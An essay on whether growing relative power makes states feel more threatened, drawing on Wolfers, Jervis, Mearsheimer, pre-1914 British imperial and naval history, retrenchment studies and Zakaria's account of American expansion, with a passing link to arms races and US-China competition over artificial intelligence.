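# Do Perceived Threats and Interests Grow with Relative Power? Evidence and Consequences for Arms Races and AI Competition

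## Does more power make a state feel safer?

A state's relative power is its military and economic capabilities compared with those of another state. Most scholars of international politics expect a gain in relative power to make a state safer, and expect its leaders to notice and relax. Since the middle of the twentieth century, a smaller group of writers has suspected that leaders often feel less safe as their states grow stronger, finding more to defend and seeing more enemies. The disagreement bears on how arms races end and on any policy, including American and Chinese policy on artificial intelligence, that depends on a comfortable lead calming the country that holds it.

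The expectation that strength brings safety comes mainly from realism, the school of thought that starts from the absence of a world government. Without one, a state under attack must rely on its own means, and the more means it has, the fewer rivals could beat it. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gave realism its modern form, held that strong states have a wide margin for error while weak ones live dangerously. John Mearsheimer extended this reasoning in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), arguing that the safest state is a hegemon, one so dominant that no other can seriously threaten it. His example is the United States. He argues in *Can China Rise Peacefully?* that one of the main reasons it can keep forces all over the world is that it faces no serious threat close to home.

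Realists disagree about how much power is enough. *The Best Defense*, a review of Mearsheimer's book in The National Interest, describes the question as whether states settle for a sufficient amount of power or keep seeking more. Mearsheimer thinks they keep seeking more, for reasons Peter Gowan sets out in *A Calculus of Power*. No government can know what margin over its neighbours would be safe or predict what a rival will be capable of in ten or twenty years. Even a state that dominates its own region worries that another great power will come to dominate a different region and then be free to interfere abroad.

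Mearsheimer predicts that a leading state will keep arming, so continued arming does not refute his view. But his view also implies that each gain in power should leave the state in less danger than before, and its leaders less afraid if they judge that danger accurately.

### Wolfers's doubt

Arnold Wolfers (1952), in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, questioned that link between strength and feeling safe. He defined objective security as the absence of threats to what a nation already has, and subjective security as the absence of fear that anyone will attack those things. The two can differ. After the First World War, the French asked for extra guarantees against Germany, but other members of the League of Nations suspected French hysteria and wanted an objective assessment of the danger.

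In a footnote, he wrote that fear of attack is "not proportionate to the relative power position of a nation". He gave no data, only a rhetorical question implying that some weak and exposed countries felt safer in 1952 than the United States, which was then fighting in Korea and facing a Soviet Union with nuclear weapons. His remark is a fair reason to doubt that more powerful countries generally feel safer than weaker ones, but it gives no reason to think that power raises fear.

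Wolfers also guessed that a nation's efforts to gain security probably depend in part on its power and opportunity to reduce danger on its own. Later writers have inferred from this that leaders see more dangers when they can do something about them, and Robert Kagan has made the same claim about Americans. But Wolfers was writing about efforts, not fear. A rich householder may buy better locks than a poor one without being more afraid of burglars, so the claim that powerful states also feel more threatened needs separate evidence.

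He also had a competing hunch that the nations most sensitive to threats might be those that had recently been attacked, or those that had lost their safety after a long period of unusual security. The United States was his example of lost safety. Americans had been slow to notice that the oceans no longer protected them, and by 1952 they might have been swinging toward excessive alarm. On this account, a strong state becomes afraid because it has lost its protection, which is much closer to what Waltz and Mearsheimer would expect.

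Wolfers disagrees with Mearsheimer most sharply about the most powerful states. He argued that a country would have to be capable of dominating the world to be absolutely secure, and that its fears would then come from within the new empire and probably grow.

### The terms

A state feels safe or threatened only in the sense that the people who run it do. A perceived threat is a decision maker's judgement that another actor has both the capability and the intention to do harm. An interest is anything a state counts as worth defending or controlling. Interest expansion means that a state comes to have more interests as its power grows. Threat inflation means seeing more threat than one would expect under standard theory, given the rival's capabilities and conduct.

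Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gives the best-known account of the security dilemma, in which many of the means by which a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe. Wolfers credits the term to John Herz. The dilemma arises because weapons that can be used to resist an attack can usually also be used to launch one. A government buys arms for protection, its neighbour cannot be sure of the purpose and buys arms too, and the first government ends up no safer and somewhat poorer. This can happen even if neither government wants anything that belongs to the other.

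### Four claims

The claim that power makes states feel threatened can mean at least four things. David Baldwin, in his work on the concept of security, warned that scholars without clear concepts talk past each other, which could easily happen in this debate.

One claim is that a strong state has more to protect. Wolfers described how a country acquires bases and security zones to guard what it already holds, and then has to guard those too. He wrote that this process, taken to its logical end, stops only at world domination. Jervis extended the point from land to influence. A powerful state takes positions on many disputes far from its core concerns, and backing down makes it look weak even when nobody would remark on a small country doing the same. Its leaders may therefore see more threats even if they judge each one accurately.

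That a strong state wants more is a separate claim. In this case, the "threat" is often an obstacle to something the state wants but does not yet have. Wolfers excluded from the study of security those governments that seek new gains even if doing so makes them less secure. He also observed that security can serve as a cloak for more enticing demands, so leaders' public talk of danger may be evidence of a desire for gains rather than of fear.

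A strong state's growth can also provoke more real opposition. Jervis pointed out that a world power can harm many other states far more than they can harm it. If it becomes nearly invulnerable, weaker states have few ways to punish its bad behaviour, so they grow apprehensive and arm. The strong state's leaders are then correct when they report more hostility.

The remaining claim is that leaders of a strong state judge the same danger to be greater than leaders of a weaker state would. It is the only one of the four that involves a mistake. It is also the most surprising and the hardest to establish, because doing so requires a standard for how great the danger really was. Wolfers conceded that nobody can measure the chance of a future attack objectively, though hindsight sometimes shows how far a government's reaction strayed from the facts.

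Real opposition and misjudgement can also reinforce each other. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate committee that any nation claiming the North Atlantic Treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them. Jervis used the exchange to show a failure of empathy in which a government, sure that its own arms are defensive and that everyone knows it, takes a rival's objection as proof that the rival is aggressive. The rival's opposition is real, but the government may be wrong about the motive behind it.

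### Why a strong state might see more threats

Several mechanisms could produce these patterns, and more than one may operate in the same country.

- Possessions need buffers. A government wants quiet on the borders of whatever it has acquired, so it extends its control outward and inherits a new border. Jervis saw this at work in Britain's imperial defence.
- Action gets cheaper. Robert Gilpin argued that a growing state finds it less costly to change the world to its liking, and so tries to change more of it.
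- The state itself gains capacity. In Fareed Zakaria's version, national wealth produces foreign ambition only when the central government has the revenue and officials to make use of it.
- Others push back. Rivals arm and form alliances against the growing power, whose leaders count more enemies because there are more of them.
- Powerful people think more intuitively. The sense of power, meaning the feeling of control and influence that comes from believing one's state has the advantage, may lead decision makers to trust gut feelings and old beliefs over new information. Where those beliefs are suspicious, the result is more alarm.
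- Some groups at home profit from alarm. Armed services gain budgets from it, arms makers gain contracts, and politicians gain an issue. Jervis noted that such pressure gives weapons a value apart from any danger they meet, which makes it harder for states satisfied with the existing order to cooperate. People who sell alarm need not share it.

Causation may also run the other way, because states that feel threatened build power. Wolfers took this to be the rule among nations facing serious threats to their security, and saw Denmark, then wholly disarmed, as an exception even among small countries. If fearful governments arm, history will include many states that are both strong and fearful, even if strength never made a state fearful. Showing that power causes fear therefore requires evidence that leaders grew more worried after their position improved, without a new provocation in between.

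### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

The cleanest comparison would present the same threat to decision makers who differ only in the power of their state. If the stronger group saw more danger, neither possessions nor real opposition could explain it, because both would be the same for everyone. Historical cases almost never allow this comparison. Between the wars, France had a larger army than Britain and was more afraid of Germany, but it also shared a land border with Germany and had just fought a war on its own soil, either of which would explain the difference. Experiments can hold such factors constant, but they require participants to imagine being in charge of a country.

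Differences in vulnerability also confound comparisons that favour the orthodox view. Jervis contrasted Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. British leaders could watch disturbances on the Continent calmly and wait until an aggressor had shown itself, while Metternich's Austria, surrounded by strong powers, claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs. Britain was safer and more relaxed, but its safety came from the sea and from political stability at home, which a larger army would not have given Austria.

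Cases in which a state's power rises but its aims do not change can help show whether strength by itself distorts leaders' judgement. If a state became much richer or better armed without acquiring new territory or commitments, and its leaders became no more fearful, that would be evidence against such distortion. It would also suggest that fear grows mainly with possessions and ambitions. If the leaders became more alarmed although their rivals' conduct had not changed, misjudgement would look more likely.

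If a state's interests widen because power makes action easier, they should narrow when the state declines and action becomes harder. Wolfers saw signs of this in 1952, when Britain was doing little to strengthen Hong Kong, although people had once counted colonies as part of the national territory. If a state's fear comes from having possessions to defend, a declining state should at first feel less safe, because it has the same frontiers and less power to hold them. It should feel safer only after retrenchment, a deliberate reduction of foreign commitments. However, aims can also shrink for reasons unrelated to power. When Wolfers wrote, many West Europeans were arguing that rearmament would destroy too much that they valued, even with national independence at stake.

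Finally, a strong state may be afraid because it expects to become weaker. At Versailles in 1919, British negotiators offered France short-term guarantees, and the French replied that the German danger would not become acute for some ten years. Germany had just been defeated, but French leaders were still afraid because they expected their advantage to disappear. The case fits the orthodox view at least as well as it fits the idea that power breeds fear, because the French feared a fall in their relative power. A historian who recorded only France's strength and its fear would miss this. The same fear can lead to preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival now to stop it from becoming stronger later. To sort such cases, we need to know whether leaders thought their lead was growing or shrinking, as well as how large it was.

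### What depends on the answer

In an arms race, each side builds up its military or strategic capability in response to the other. A lead is the margin, in capability or time, by which one side is ahead. There is a reasonable argument that a lead can encourage restraint. Jervis reasoned that a state able to survive being cheated or surprised can wait. It need not match every increase in a rival's arms or react to the first ambiguous sign of a threat, and its restraint gives others less to fear. Wolfers also gives a reason to expect restraint, which is that nations find security a burden and try to keep the effort at the lowest level they consider adequate.

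Both arguments depend on what "adequate" means and whether that standard stays fixed. Jervis showed how a race can die down when defence is easier than attack. Suppose one side adds ten units of arms. The other can restore its safety with, say, five, the first side then needs only two or three in reply, and the increments shrink until they stop. He added that this works only if the states have reasonable requirements for feeling secure. If a leading state's requirements rise with its power, each gain creates a new shortfall and the increments need not shrink. Meanwhile, the rival sees a stronger opponent still arming and concludes that it is a threat.

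In Jervis's account, Americans debating the hydrogen bomb disagreed about whether their country's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead in the new weapon. Opponents of a crash programme thought it was, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain.

The effect of a lead also depends on which of the four claims is true. If strong states worry because they have more to protect, a country that pulls ahead in weapons or technology without taking on new commitments has no reason to become more afraid, and may well slow down. If they worry because others really do oppose them, the leader can reduce its fear by reassuring its rivals, provided they believe the reassurance. But if the sense of having the advantage itself distorts judgement, widening the lead will distort it further, and the leader will sincerely describe each new effort as a response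 to danger.

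## Britain before 1914: the frontiers of India, the naval race and retrenchment

In the decades before the First World War, Britain ruled the largest empire and kept the strongest navy in the world, and its ministers worried about both. Over the same period, the economies of the United States and Germany outgrew Britain's. British records therefore show what leaders feared and claimed while their country was far ahead, and what they gave up as its lead shrank.

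### The gateways of India

Jervis argued that even a state that would be content with what it has may expand to create a buffer. Because nobody guarantees its borders, its leaders try to control, or at least neutralise, the land next to them. If another great power has a stake in that land, the attempt alarms that power, which may resist. If no great power is there, the state takes the land and gains a new border with unsettled country beyond it, which its leaders have the same reason to control. Jervis wrote that expansion under these conditions "tends to feed on itself". This can happen without anyone being greedy or misjudging a danger. The process ends when the state meets a strong rival or runs out of troops, so a more powerful state can carry it further.

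India was the standard example. British forces annexed Sind in 1843 and the Punjab in 1849, and fought two wars in Afghanistan to keep Russian influence out. By 1903 officers planning India's defence were arguing about railways in Seistan, where eastern Persia meets Afghanistan. Jervis quotes an army memorandum from that year, by W. G. Nicholson, which compared three possibilities. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage; if only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive advantage; and if both did, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would merely have spent the money. Nicholson concluded that Britain should build. He never considered what would happen if neither side built, which Jervis thought strongly biased the analysis. Nicholson also classed much the same railway as defensive if Britain built it and offensive if Russia did.

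The best-known complaint about this process came from Arthur Balfour, prime minister from 1902 to 1905 and later foreign secretary. He said that every five years or so he found "a new sphere which we have got to guard" to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept getting further from India. Jervis quotes the remark as typical of those who opposed colonial expansion. Balfour made it on 9 December 1918, four weeks after the armistice with Germany, according to the minutes in Qatar Digital Library's *Papers of the War Cabinet's Eastern Committee* (1919), though a reader could easily take it for a pre-war remark. The committee was discussing whether British troops should stay for a time in the Caucasus, more than a thousand miles from the Indian frontier.

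The complaint is more interesting because Britain had just won the war. Balfour told the committee that ten years earlier Mesopotamia and the railway to Baghdad had frightened the General Staff "out of their wits". British forces had since removed that danger, he said, and now the General Staff was just as afraid of the Caucasus. Yet before the war Russia, a great military power that the British had no means of hitting, had held the Caucasus. In the Qatar Digital Library transcript, he recalls that the British had been rather anxious about India then, as they always were, but "did not tremble". With the Russians gone, he thought the region "far safer now" for India than it had ever been. If he was right, the army was asking for more protection against a smaller danger, which would be consistent with threat inflation.

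Lord Curzon, who was chairing the meeting, defended the generals. He said that when British and Russian diplomats divided Persia into zones in 1907, Lord Kitchener had advised that the defence of India required only a strip along Persia's eastern edge. The war had proved Kitchener wrong. According to the next page of the Qatar Digital Library transcript, India's defence had spread to Hamadan, Tehran and "right away to Baku". Curzon insisted that he had struggled against this as much as anyone.

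He had a point, because Russia's army collapsed in 1917 and Ottoman troops entered Baku in September 1918, so British officers had faced a real gap. But by December the Ottoman Empire had surrendered. Balfour was arguing against an occupation, so he had good reason to make the General Staff look foolish. The exchange does not include the General Staff's own estimate of the danger.

Still, what ministers and officers counted as necessary for India's defence grew with their means of holding territory, as the idea of interest expansion predicts. In 1907, when the government wanted an agreement with Russia and had few troops to spare, it considered a small strip of Persia enough. In 1918, when British soldiers were already on the Caspian, the line they considered necessary ran all the way there. These requirements could have grown even if nobody had become more frightened.

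Britain had other motives too. Balfour warned that an open-ended occupation of the road to the Baku oilfields would look damning at the peace conference. Curzon said that nobody except Britain had any interest in the Caucasus "unless it be an aggressive interest". Jervis found the same failure of empathy in Acheson. But Curzon admitted that Britain lacked the men for a permanent occupation, and the last British troops left the region in 1920.

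A defender of the orthodox view can reply that India was where Britain was weak. John Darwin writes in *Victorian origins*, a chapter of his history of the British Empire, that "much nonsense is talked of Victorian 'hegemony'". Even the belligerent Lord Palmerston knew that British strength was limited, especially on land, and a navy could do little to stop a Russian army marching through Afghanistan. According to a British wartime statement in the U.S. State Department's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States*, the problems that the Committee of Imperial Defence, the cabinet's new planning body, took up when it began work in about 1902 were how to keep Russia out of India and how to deal with a war against France.

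In May 1905 Balfour told the House of Commons that Russia's strategic railways had compelled the government to study how Russia might invade India, as an American newspaper reported under the headline *Latest Nightmare of Great Britain*. He passed on Kitchener's view that India would need eight infantry divisions from Britain relatively early in such a war, and said that Britain should treat any attempt to extend the Russian lines into Afghanistan as direct aggression. Russia was then losing a war to Japan and had been beaten at Mukden two months earlier. The worry was not absurd, because the railways would still be there when that war ended, but it shows that Russia's visible weakness did little to calm British planners.

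### Governors and their neighbours

The British Empire grew for much of the nineteenth century even though the government in London opposed expansion, whereas Jervis describes expansion as though a government had decided on it. John S. Galbraith (1960) writes in *The "Turbulent Frontier" as a Factor in British Expansion* that the businessmen who increasingly dominated British policy in those years wanted colonies to pay their own way. Free traders such as Richard Cobden regarded the empire as an expensive relic.

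Galbraith attributes the expansion of Britain's colonial frontiers to officials on the spot. A governor at the Cape or in India was weeks or months from London by ship. He had soldiers and had to keep order along a border with weaker and often divided neighbours. When raids or a disputed succession disturbed the border, annexing the troublesome district was the obvious remedy, but the governor or his successor then met the same trouble on its far side. Ministers learned of the annexation afterwards, when withdrawing would look worse than staying.

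His cases come from India, Malaya and southern Africa. In 1784 Parliament declared schemes of conquest in India repugnant to the wishes of the nation. Lord Wellesley, governor-general from 1798, still conquered much of India, and Lord Cornwallis, whom London sent to reverse the policy, died within three months of arriving. In 1873 the colonial secretary, Lord Kimberley, asked Sir Andrew Clarke to look into disorder in the Malay states and report on what might be done. Before reporting, Clarke signed a treaty in early 1874 and placed a British adviser in Perak. Local people killed the adviser the following year, and British troops invaded.

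The British government sometimes reversed annexations made by its officials abroad. Sir Benjamin D'Urban annexed territory east of the Cape Colony in 1835, and within months the colonial secretary, Lord Glenelg, ordered him to give it up. Sir Harry Smith annexed the land beyond the Orange River in 1848, and the government abandoned it in 1854.

These cases suggest that power raised fear through the local balance of force. Ministers in London did not see more threats as Britain grew richer, and many of them wanted less empire. But men on the frontier who had troops, and whose neighbours could not resist them, found annexation the easiest way to deal with trouble that a weaker colony would have had to tolerate. Annexation then gave ministers a longer frontier to worry about. A study of national leaders' beliefs alone would miss the origin of many of their later worries.

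### The navy and its rivals

The navy gives a cleaner test because contemporaries could count ships. The Naval Defence Act of 1889 provided £21.5 million for seventy vessels, including ten battleships. The government also announced a two-power standard, under which the British fleet should at least equal the next two strongest fleets combined, then those of France and Russia. Britain still directed its fleet largely against these two countries in 1897, according to History of War's *German Battleship Classes of the First World War*.

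Two scares came before the Act. In the summer of 1884 the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy, told the House of Lords that he would find it hard to decide how to spend extra money. That September the journalist W. T. Stead published a series of articles claiming that the French navy had nearly caught up with Britain's. By December the First Lord was asking for about £5.5 million. France had been building steadily, but its fleet had not changed greatly between July and December. Stead got much of his information from naval officers who wanted more ships, including Captain John Fisher.

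The scare of 1888 began with reports that the French were assembling warships at Toulon. Three admirals who reported on that year's manoeuvres then judged the fleet too weak for an offensive war against even one great power. Britain had the largest navy in the world on both occasions, but people were alarmed because they believed others were closing the gap. The new ships eased the alarm only briefly, since France and Russia kept building and became allies, and another scare in 1893 led to another building programme.

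Germany joined the competition in 1898. Bismarck, the German chancellor until 1890, had reportedly called the British navy "the greatest factor for peace in Europe" in 1889. Eight years later Admiral Alfred Tirpitz, the new head of the Imperial Naval Office, called Britain Germany's "most dangerous enemy". Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, gives both remarks. The first comes from the memoirs of Lord Charles Beresford, a British admiral who campaigned for a bigger navy and would have welcomed such praise. Even allowing for his bias, the German view of Britain changed a great deal while German power was growing quickly.

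The British fleet had grown too, but Germany also had more for it to attack. By the late 1890s Germany had colonies and a large overseas trade, and the Germans knew that Britain could use both as leverage in any quarrel. Jervis thought the British often overlooked this. The German case fits the claim that a rising state feels more threatened because it has more to protect. It fits at least as well with the claim that a rising state wants more, since Tirpitz hoped a fleet would make Britain take Germany's overseas demands seriously.

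Tirpitz argued that Germany could deter Britain without matching the Royal Navy, a view now known as the risk theory. Germany needed a fleet strong enough that Britain, even if it won a war, would lose too many ships to face France and Russia afterwards. He expected British leaders to see this and avoid a war. *The "Risk Fleet"* (1900), published by German History in Documents and Images, reproduces part of a memorandum on the subject from Tirpitz's office, titled "Securing Germany against an English Attack". The law of 1898 provided for nineteen battleships and eight smaller armoured ships for coastal defence, and a second law in 1900 doubled the planned battle fleet.

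According to a second article by Weapons and Warfare, Tirpitz eventually wanted sixty large ships and estimated that Britain could build no more than ninety over the next twenty years. German planners believed that a fleet one third smaller than its attacker could win a battle in the North Sea. The calculation depended on Britain keeping its ships scattered and continuing to quarrel with France and Russia, but Britain brought its battleships home and settled with both countries.

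Tirpitz's plan also required Germany to get through a period when its fleet was large enough to antagonize Britain but too small to deter it. Fisher, by then the navy's professional head, suggested to King Edward VII that Britain should destroy the German fleet in harbour without warning, and the king told him he must be mad. In the winter of 1904 to 1905, some German leaders feared such an attack. In those months Germany, the weaker side, was more frightened than Britain, as Mearsheimer would expect.

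HMS Dreadnought entered service in December 1906 with ten twelve-inch guns, where earlier battleships had carried four, and with turbines that made it faster than any of them. Every older battleship lost much of its value. Britain had more of these than any other country, so building Dreadnought cut a good part of its own lead. Fisher could argue that other navies were about to build similar ships and that Britain did better to be first. Even so, all navies had few or no ships of the new type at the start, and from 1908 Germany laid down four large ships a year.

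The scare of 1909 followed. At the end of March Britain had five of the new ships in service, counting battle cruisers, which were faster and more lightly armoured. Germany would have none until October. The panic was about Germany's future strength, and ministers told the Commons that it might have seventeen by the spring of 1912. The Admiralty wanted six new ships that year, David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill thought four enough, and after a public campaign the government ordered eight. In the spring of 1912 Germany had nine in service and Britain about fifteen.

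The British forecast was nearly double the real number, though officials had some grounds for it. Tirpitz had placed contracts for some ships before the Reichstag, the German parliament, voted the money, and German yards could have built faster than they did. The historian Lawrence Sondhaus compares the rhetoric of the naval race to that of the "missile gap", the later American belief that the Soviet Union led in missiles.

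In March 1912 Churchill, as First Lord, announced that Britain would keep 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany and lay down two ships for every one that Germany added to its existing programme. Such a rule ties one side's building directly to the other's, a reaction that Lewis Fry Richardson later put into equations. In 1914 Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service or under construction and Germany had 26, a margin of 73 per cent, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). The same article concludes that the race was "decided almost as soon as it started" and that clear-headed observers in both countries knew it at once.

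The naval record mostly favours the orthodox view. Reports of foreign building preceded every scare, and people were frightened because they expected Britain to lose its lead. British requirements also did not simply rise with British strength. The government asked for equality with two rivals in 1889 and for ten per cent more than that in 1908. By 1912 the United States had one of the three largest navies, and the British government settled for a margin over Germany alone.

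The alarm of 1909 fits less well, because it was much greater than the danger turned out to be and came while Britain's existing naval lead was still comfortable. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, best explained the alarm when he told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no naval victory would bring the British any nearer to Berlin. A country whose survival depends on a single lead has good reason to watch that lead closely, but may still misjudge it.

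### Giving things up

Britain also offers a test of whether interests narrow as power declines. Between 1896 and 1907 its governments made substantial concessions. They accepted arbitration over Venezuela's border under American pressure and in 1901 surrendered the right to share control of a future Central American canal. In 1903 a British judge sided with the Americans over Alaska's boundary, which infuriated Canadians, and in the next few years Britain withdrew its garrisons from Canada. The 1902 alliance with Japan gave Britain a partner against Russia in East Asia, and by 1905 the Admiralty had brought its battleships home from China. A 1904 agreement with France settled disputes over Egypt and Morocco, and a 1907 agreement with Russia dealt with Persia, Afghanistan and Tibet.

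H-Diplo's *Roundtable XV 18* (2014) describes the standard interpretation, in which a declining Britain shared out its responsibilities to concentrate on Germany. More recent historians dispute this, partly because much of it comes from the naval historian Arthur Marder, whose archival work they consider weaker than his reputation. If they are right that Britain was not really in decline, its concessions provide little evidence of how declining states behave.

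The motive is also uncertain. In his *Memorandum on the present state of British Relations with France and Germany* (1907), Eyre Crowe, a Foreign Office official who distrusted Germany, attributed the French agreement to both countries' desire to end a constant source of friction. Leaders can reduce their aims in response to decline only if they notice it, and Aaron Friedberg concludes in *The Weary Titan*, a study of Britain from 1895 to 1905, that statesmen can be slow to notice a change in their country's position because they rely on simple and often misleading measures of it.

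The political scientists Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent have tested retrenchment on a larger set of cases. For MacDonald and Parent (2011), in *Graceful Decline?*, a great power is in acute decline if it loses its place in the ranking of countries by share of world output and does not recover it for at least five years. They found eighteen such cases since 1870. Their summary of the results in the Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment* gives these figures:

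- Between eleven and fifteen of the eighteen states retrenched. The faster a state fell, the more it cut.
- Over five years the declining states reduced their military personnel by 0.8 per cent on average, while other great powers added 2.1 per cent. Military spending rose by 2.2 per cent among the decliners and by 8.4 per cent among the others.
- States in steep decline signed an average of 3.6 new alliance agreements over five years, against 1.75 for the average great power.
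- Declining states were 26 per cent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute.
- War broke out near the moment of transition in between one and four cases.

These results count against the fear that a declining power will usually attack while it still can. Parent goes further in the University of Notre Dame's *Joseph Parent on what happens when great powers decline*, calling decline "one of the biggest causes of peace". He explains that states knew a war would end badly for them. The results also support half of the claim that interests grow and shrink with power, since commitments shrank along with means.

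The other half concerns fear, which MacDonald and Parent did not measure. A government may sign alliances and avoid disputes because it is calmer or because it is more frightened, and the figures would look the same. Their finding that retrenchment works is also weaker than it sounds. Six of fifteen retrenching states regained their former rank and no other state did, but if fifteen retrenched, there were only three others to compare them with.

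Defense One (2018) raised a different doubt about the pair's later book, noting that Britain supplies six of its sixteen cases and that losing first place may affect a country far more than slipping from third to fourth. In *Correspondence* (2012), Kyle Haynes and William Thompson also challenged the 2011 article.

Britain after the South African War of 1899 to 1902, which it won at great expense, is one of MacDonald and Parent's favourite examples. In the introduction to their book *Twilight of the Titans* (2018), they write that leaders of both parties then cut defence costs, closed outlying bases and looked for friends abroad, and that these measures were not aimed primarily at Germany until much later.

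If British fear had come mainly from having too much to defend, it should have eased after this. Anxiety about India did ease for some years, and Kitchener's narrow strip of Persia dates from that period. But Japan had just destroyed most of the Russian navy, which would also have eased it. The worst naval scare came two years after the agreement with Russia, so British leaders may have begun to fear a different rival instead.

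At least one official thought the empire's size was the problem. Crowe's memorandum argued that a country supreme at sea is the neighbour of every country with a coast, and will arouse general jealousy and fear unless it serves interests that others share. Lord Sanderson, recently retired as head of the Foreign Office, replied that to a foreigner the British Empire must look like a sprawling giant that has gouty fingers and toes and screams whenever anybody comes near.

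### Snyder's rival account

Jack Snyder, in *Myths of Empire* (1991), looks for the cause in domestic politics. Expansion brings large gains to a few groups, such as armed services and firms with overseas business, while its costs are spread thinly across everyone else, so only those few groups organise. None of them can win over a government alone, so they support each other's projects, and the country ends up pursuing all of them at once and making more enemies than any one group intended. They justify expansion to the public on grounds of security, arguing that if one outpost falls the next will follow, so the country must move forward to be safe. Politicians who repeat this for long enough may come to believe it or find that they cannot retract it. Snyder tests the theory against realism and against simple misperception in five countries, including Germany and Victorian Britain.

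Germany fits his argument best. Its landowners got tariffs on grain, which angered Russia, while its industrialists and navy got a fleet, which angered Britain. Hardly anyone planning for German security from the beginning would have chosen to provoke both countries. Tirpitz also wanted a fixed shipbuilding programme to free the navy from the Reichstag's control over its budget, an aim unrelated to any British threat.

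British events also offer Snyder some support. Naval officers contributed to the scare of 1884. For several years before the 1909 scare, H. H. Mulliner, who managed an armaments firm short of orders, warned the government that the German arms maker Krupp was expanding.

Other evidence fits Snyder's theory less well. MacDonald and Parent conclude that earlier writers exaggerated how far interest groups prevent retrenchment, and British governments of both parties did cut back. Snyder's theory can account for this, because it predicts less overexpansion in countries that industrialised early, as Britain did, where interests were more diffuse. Britain is therefore a weak test of his theory, because both accounts predict much the same behaviour there.

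He has more trouble explaining Galbraith's governors, who expanded the empire against the wishes of the commercial interests that dominated policy at home, and the meeting of December 1918. The minutes of that meeting were secret, and nobody there was trying to persuade voters. If the generals exaggerated the danger to India, they did so either because they believed it or because armies also exaggerate threats to persuade cabinets.

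Churchill's career is good evidence for a narrower version of Snyder's argument. In 1909 he had social reforms to pay for, and he judged four new battleships to be enough. In 1911 he moved to the Admiralty, and by the winter of 1913 to 1914 he was fighting Lloyd George, his old ally in the cabinet, for the largest naval budget in British history. Britain's lead over Germany had not collapsed in the meantime, but Churchill now ran the department that bought the ships.

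## The United States from 1865 to 1908, and other states that grew without expanding

Britain already had an empire to defend, so its record cannot easily show how growth alone changes a country's aims. The United States after the Civil War is a better case. It became richer than any European country and had no powerful neighbour, yet it acquired almost nothing overseas for about a quarter of a century before it began to expand in the 1890s. West Germany and Japan also grew rich after 1945, but neither sought territory or a military role far from home.

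### Expansion as a calculation

In *War and Change in World Politics*, Robert Gilpin (1981) proposes that a state tries to change the international system if it expects the benefits to exceed the costs. The change may involve territory, influence over other governments or the rules of the world economy. The state keeps expanding until the marginal cost of expanding further is at least as great as the marginal benefit. Like economists studying consumers, Gilpin assumes only that leaders behave as if they made this calculation.

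As a state grows more powerful, expansion costs it less. Gilpin gives no figures, but suppose that successive steps of expansion are worth $10 billion, $8 billion, $6 billion, $4 billion and $2 billion to a state, and that each step costs $7 billion. The state takes two steps and stops, because the third would cost more than it is worth. If growth cuts the cost to $5 billion a step, it takes three steps, and at $3 billion it takes four. The state expands further even though its neighbours are no more hostile and its leaders are no greedier.

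Growth also raises a country's income, which lets it buy more of most things, and Gilpin expects it to choose more security as well as more welfare. Its demand for security can rise without any increase in danger or fear, although Gilpin does say that a growing state extends its control to make itself more secure.

Expansion eventually stops being profitable. At first each gain makes the next one cheaper, because the state can use what it has taken and spread its costs more widely. Later, costs rise and returns fall. Gilpin thinks a plot of an empire's size against time will usually look like a stretched S, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat top. Once growth levels off, the cost of holding the position tends to grow faster than the economy that pays for it. British ministers made roughly this complaint around 1900.

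Gilpin did not think that growing power automatically leads a state to expand. He argued that the people who bear the burdens of expansion must expect to benefit from it themselves. His example came from the Greek historian Polybius, who admired Spartan soldiers but noticed that Spartan law gave them no reason to conquer anyone, whereas Rome rewarded its citizens with glory. Jack Snyder also explains overexpansion by who within a state benefits from it and who bears the burdens.

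Gilpin described his ideas as generalisations from history that nobody had yet tested scientifically. They are also hard to prove wrong. If a growing state does not expand, one can always say that the costs must have been high or the benefits low. A proper test needs a list of the opportunities a state had to expand, made without first looking at which ones it took.

### A rich country with a weak government

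Fareed Zakaria came close to such a test. In *From Wealth to Power* (1998), he writes that by 1885 the United States was the richest country in the world but still a minor power by every military, political and diplomatic measure. Historians had usually asked why the country began to expand in the 1890s. Gideon Rose explains in his review of several books on power and policy, *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy* (1998), that Zakaria wanted to know why it had not expanded more and sooner.

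In *From Wealth to Power*, Fareed Zakaria listed the opportunities for American governments to extend their influence abroad between 1865 and 1908, in places as varied as Canada, the Dominican Republic and Iceland. For each, he asked what the government did and which theory best explained it. Amr Sabet's review of the book in the *American Journal of Islamic Social Sciences* gives the total as 54, with 22 between 1865 and 1889 and 32 between 1889 and 1908.

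The United States took six of the first 22 opportunities to expand, or 27 per cent, and 25 of the next 32, or 78 per cent. According to a 1999 review of *From Wealth to Power* by FEE, a free-market foundation, the most important of the early six were the purchase of Alaska in 1867 and the start of an ocean-going navy in the 1880s. The later 25 included the annexation of Hawaii and the taking of Cuba, Puerto Rico and the Philippines from Spain in 1898.

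Early in this period, presidents and their secretaries of state wanted to acquire territory. In 1867 Secretary of State William Seward signed a treaty to buy the Danish West Indies, but the Senate never approved it. President Ulysses Grant then tried to annex the Dominican Republic, but in 1870 the Senate split evenly on his treaty, which needed a two-thirds majority.

Zakaria's explanation distinguishes national power from state power, which is, in a phrase Rose quotes, "that portion of national power the government can extract for its purposes". After the Civil War, the United States was a strong nation with a weak state. The federal government had few officials, the individual states did much of the governing, and Congress kept control of the money. Zakaria's theory, which he called state-centred realism, predicts that leaders will expand their country's interests abroad when they see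 state power increase, which may happen long after the country becomes rich.

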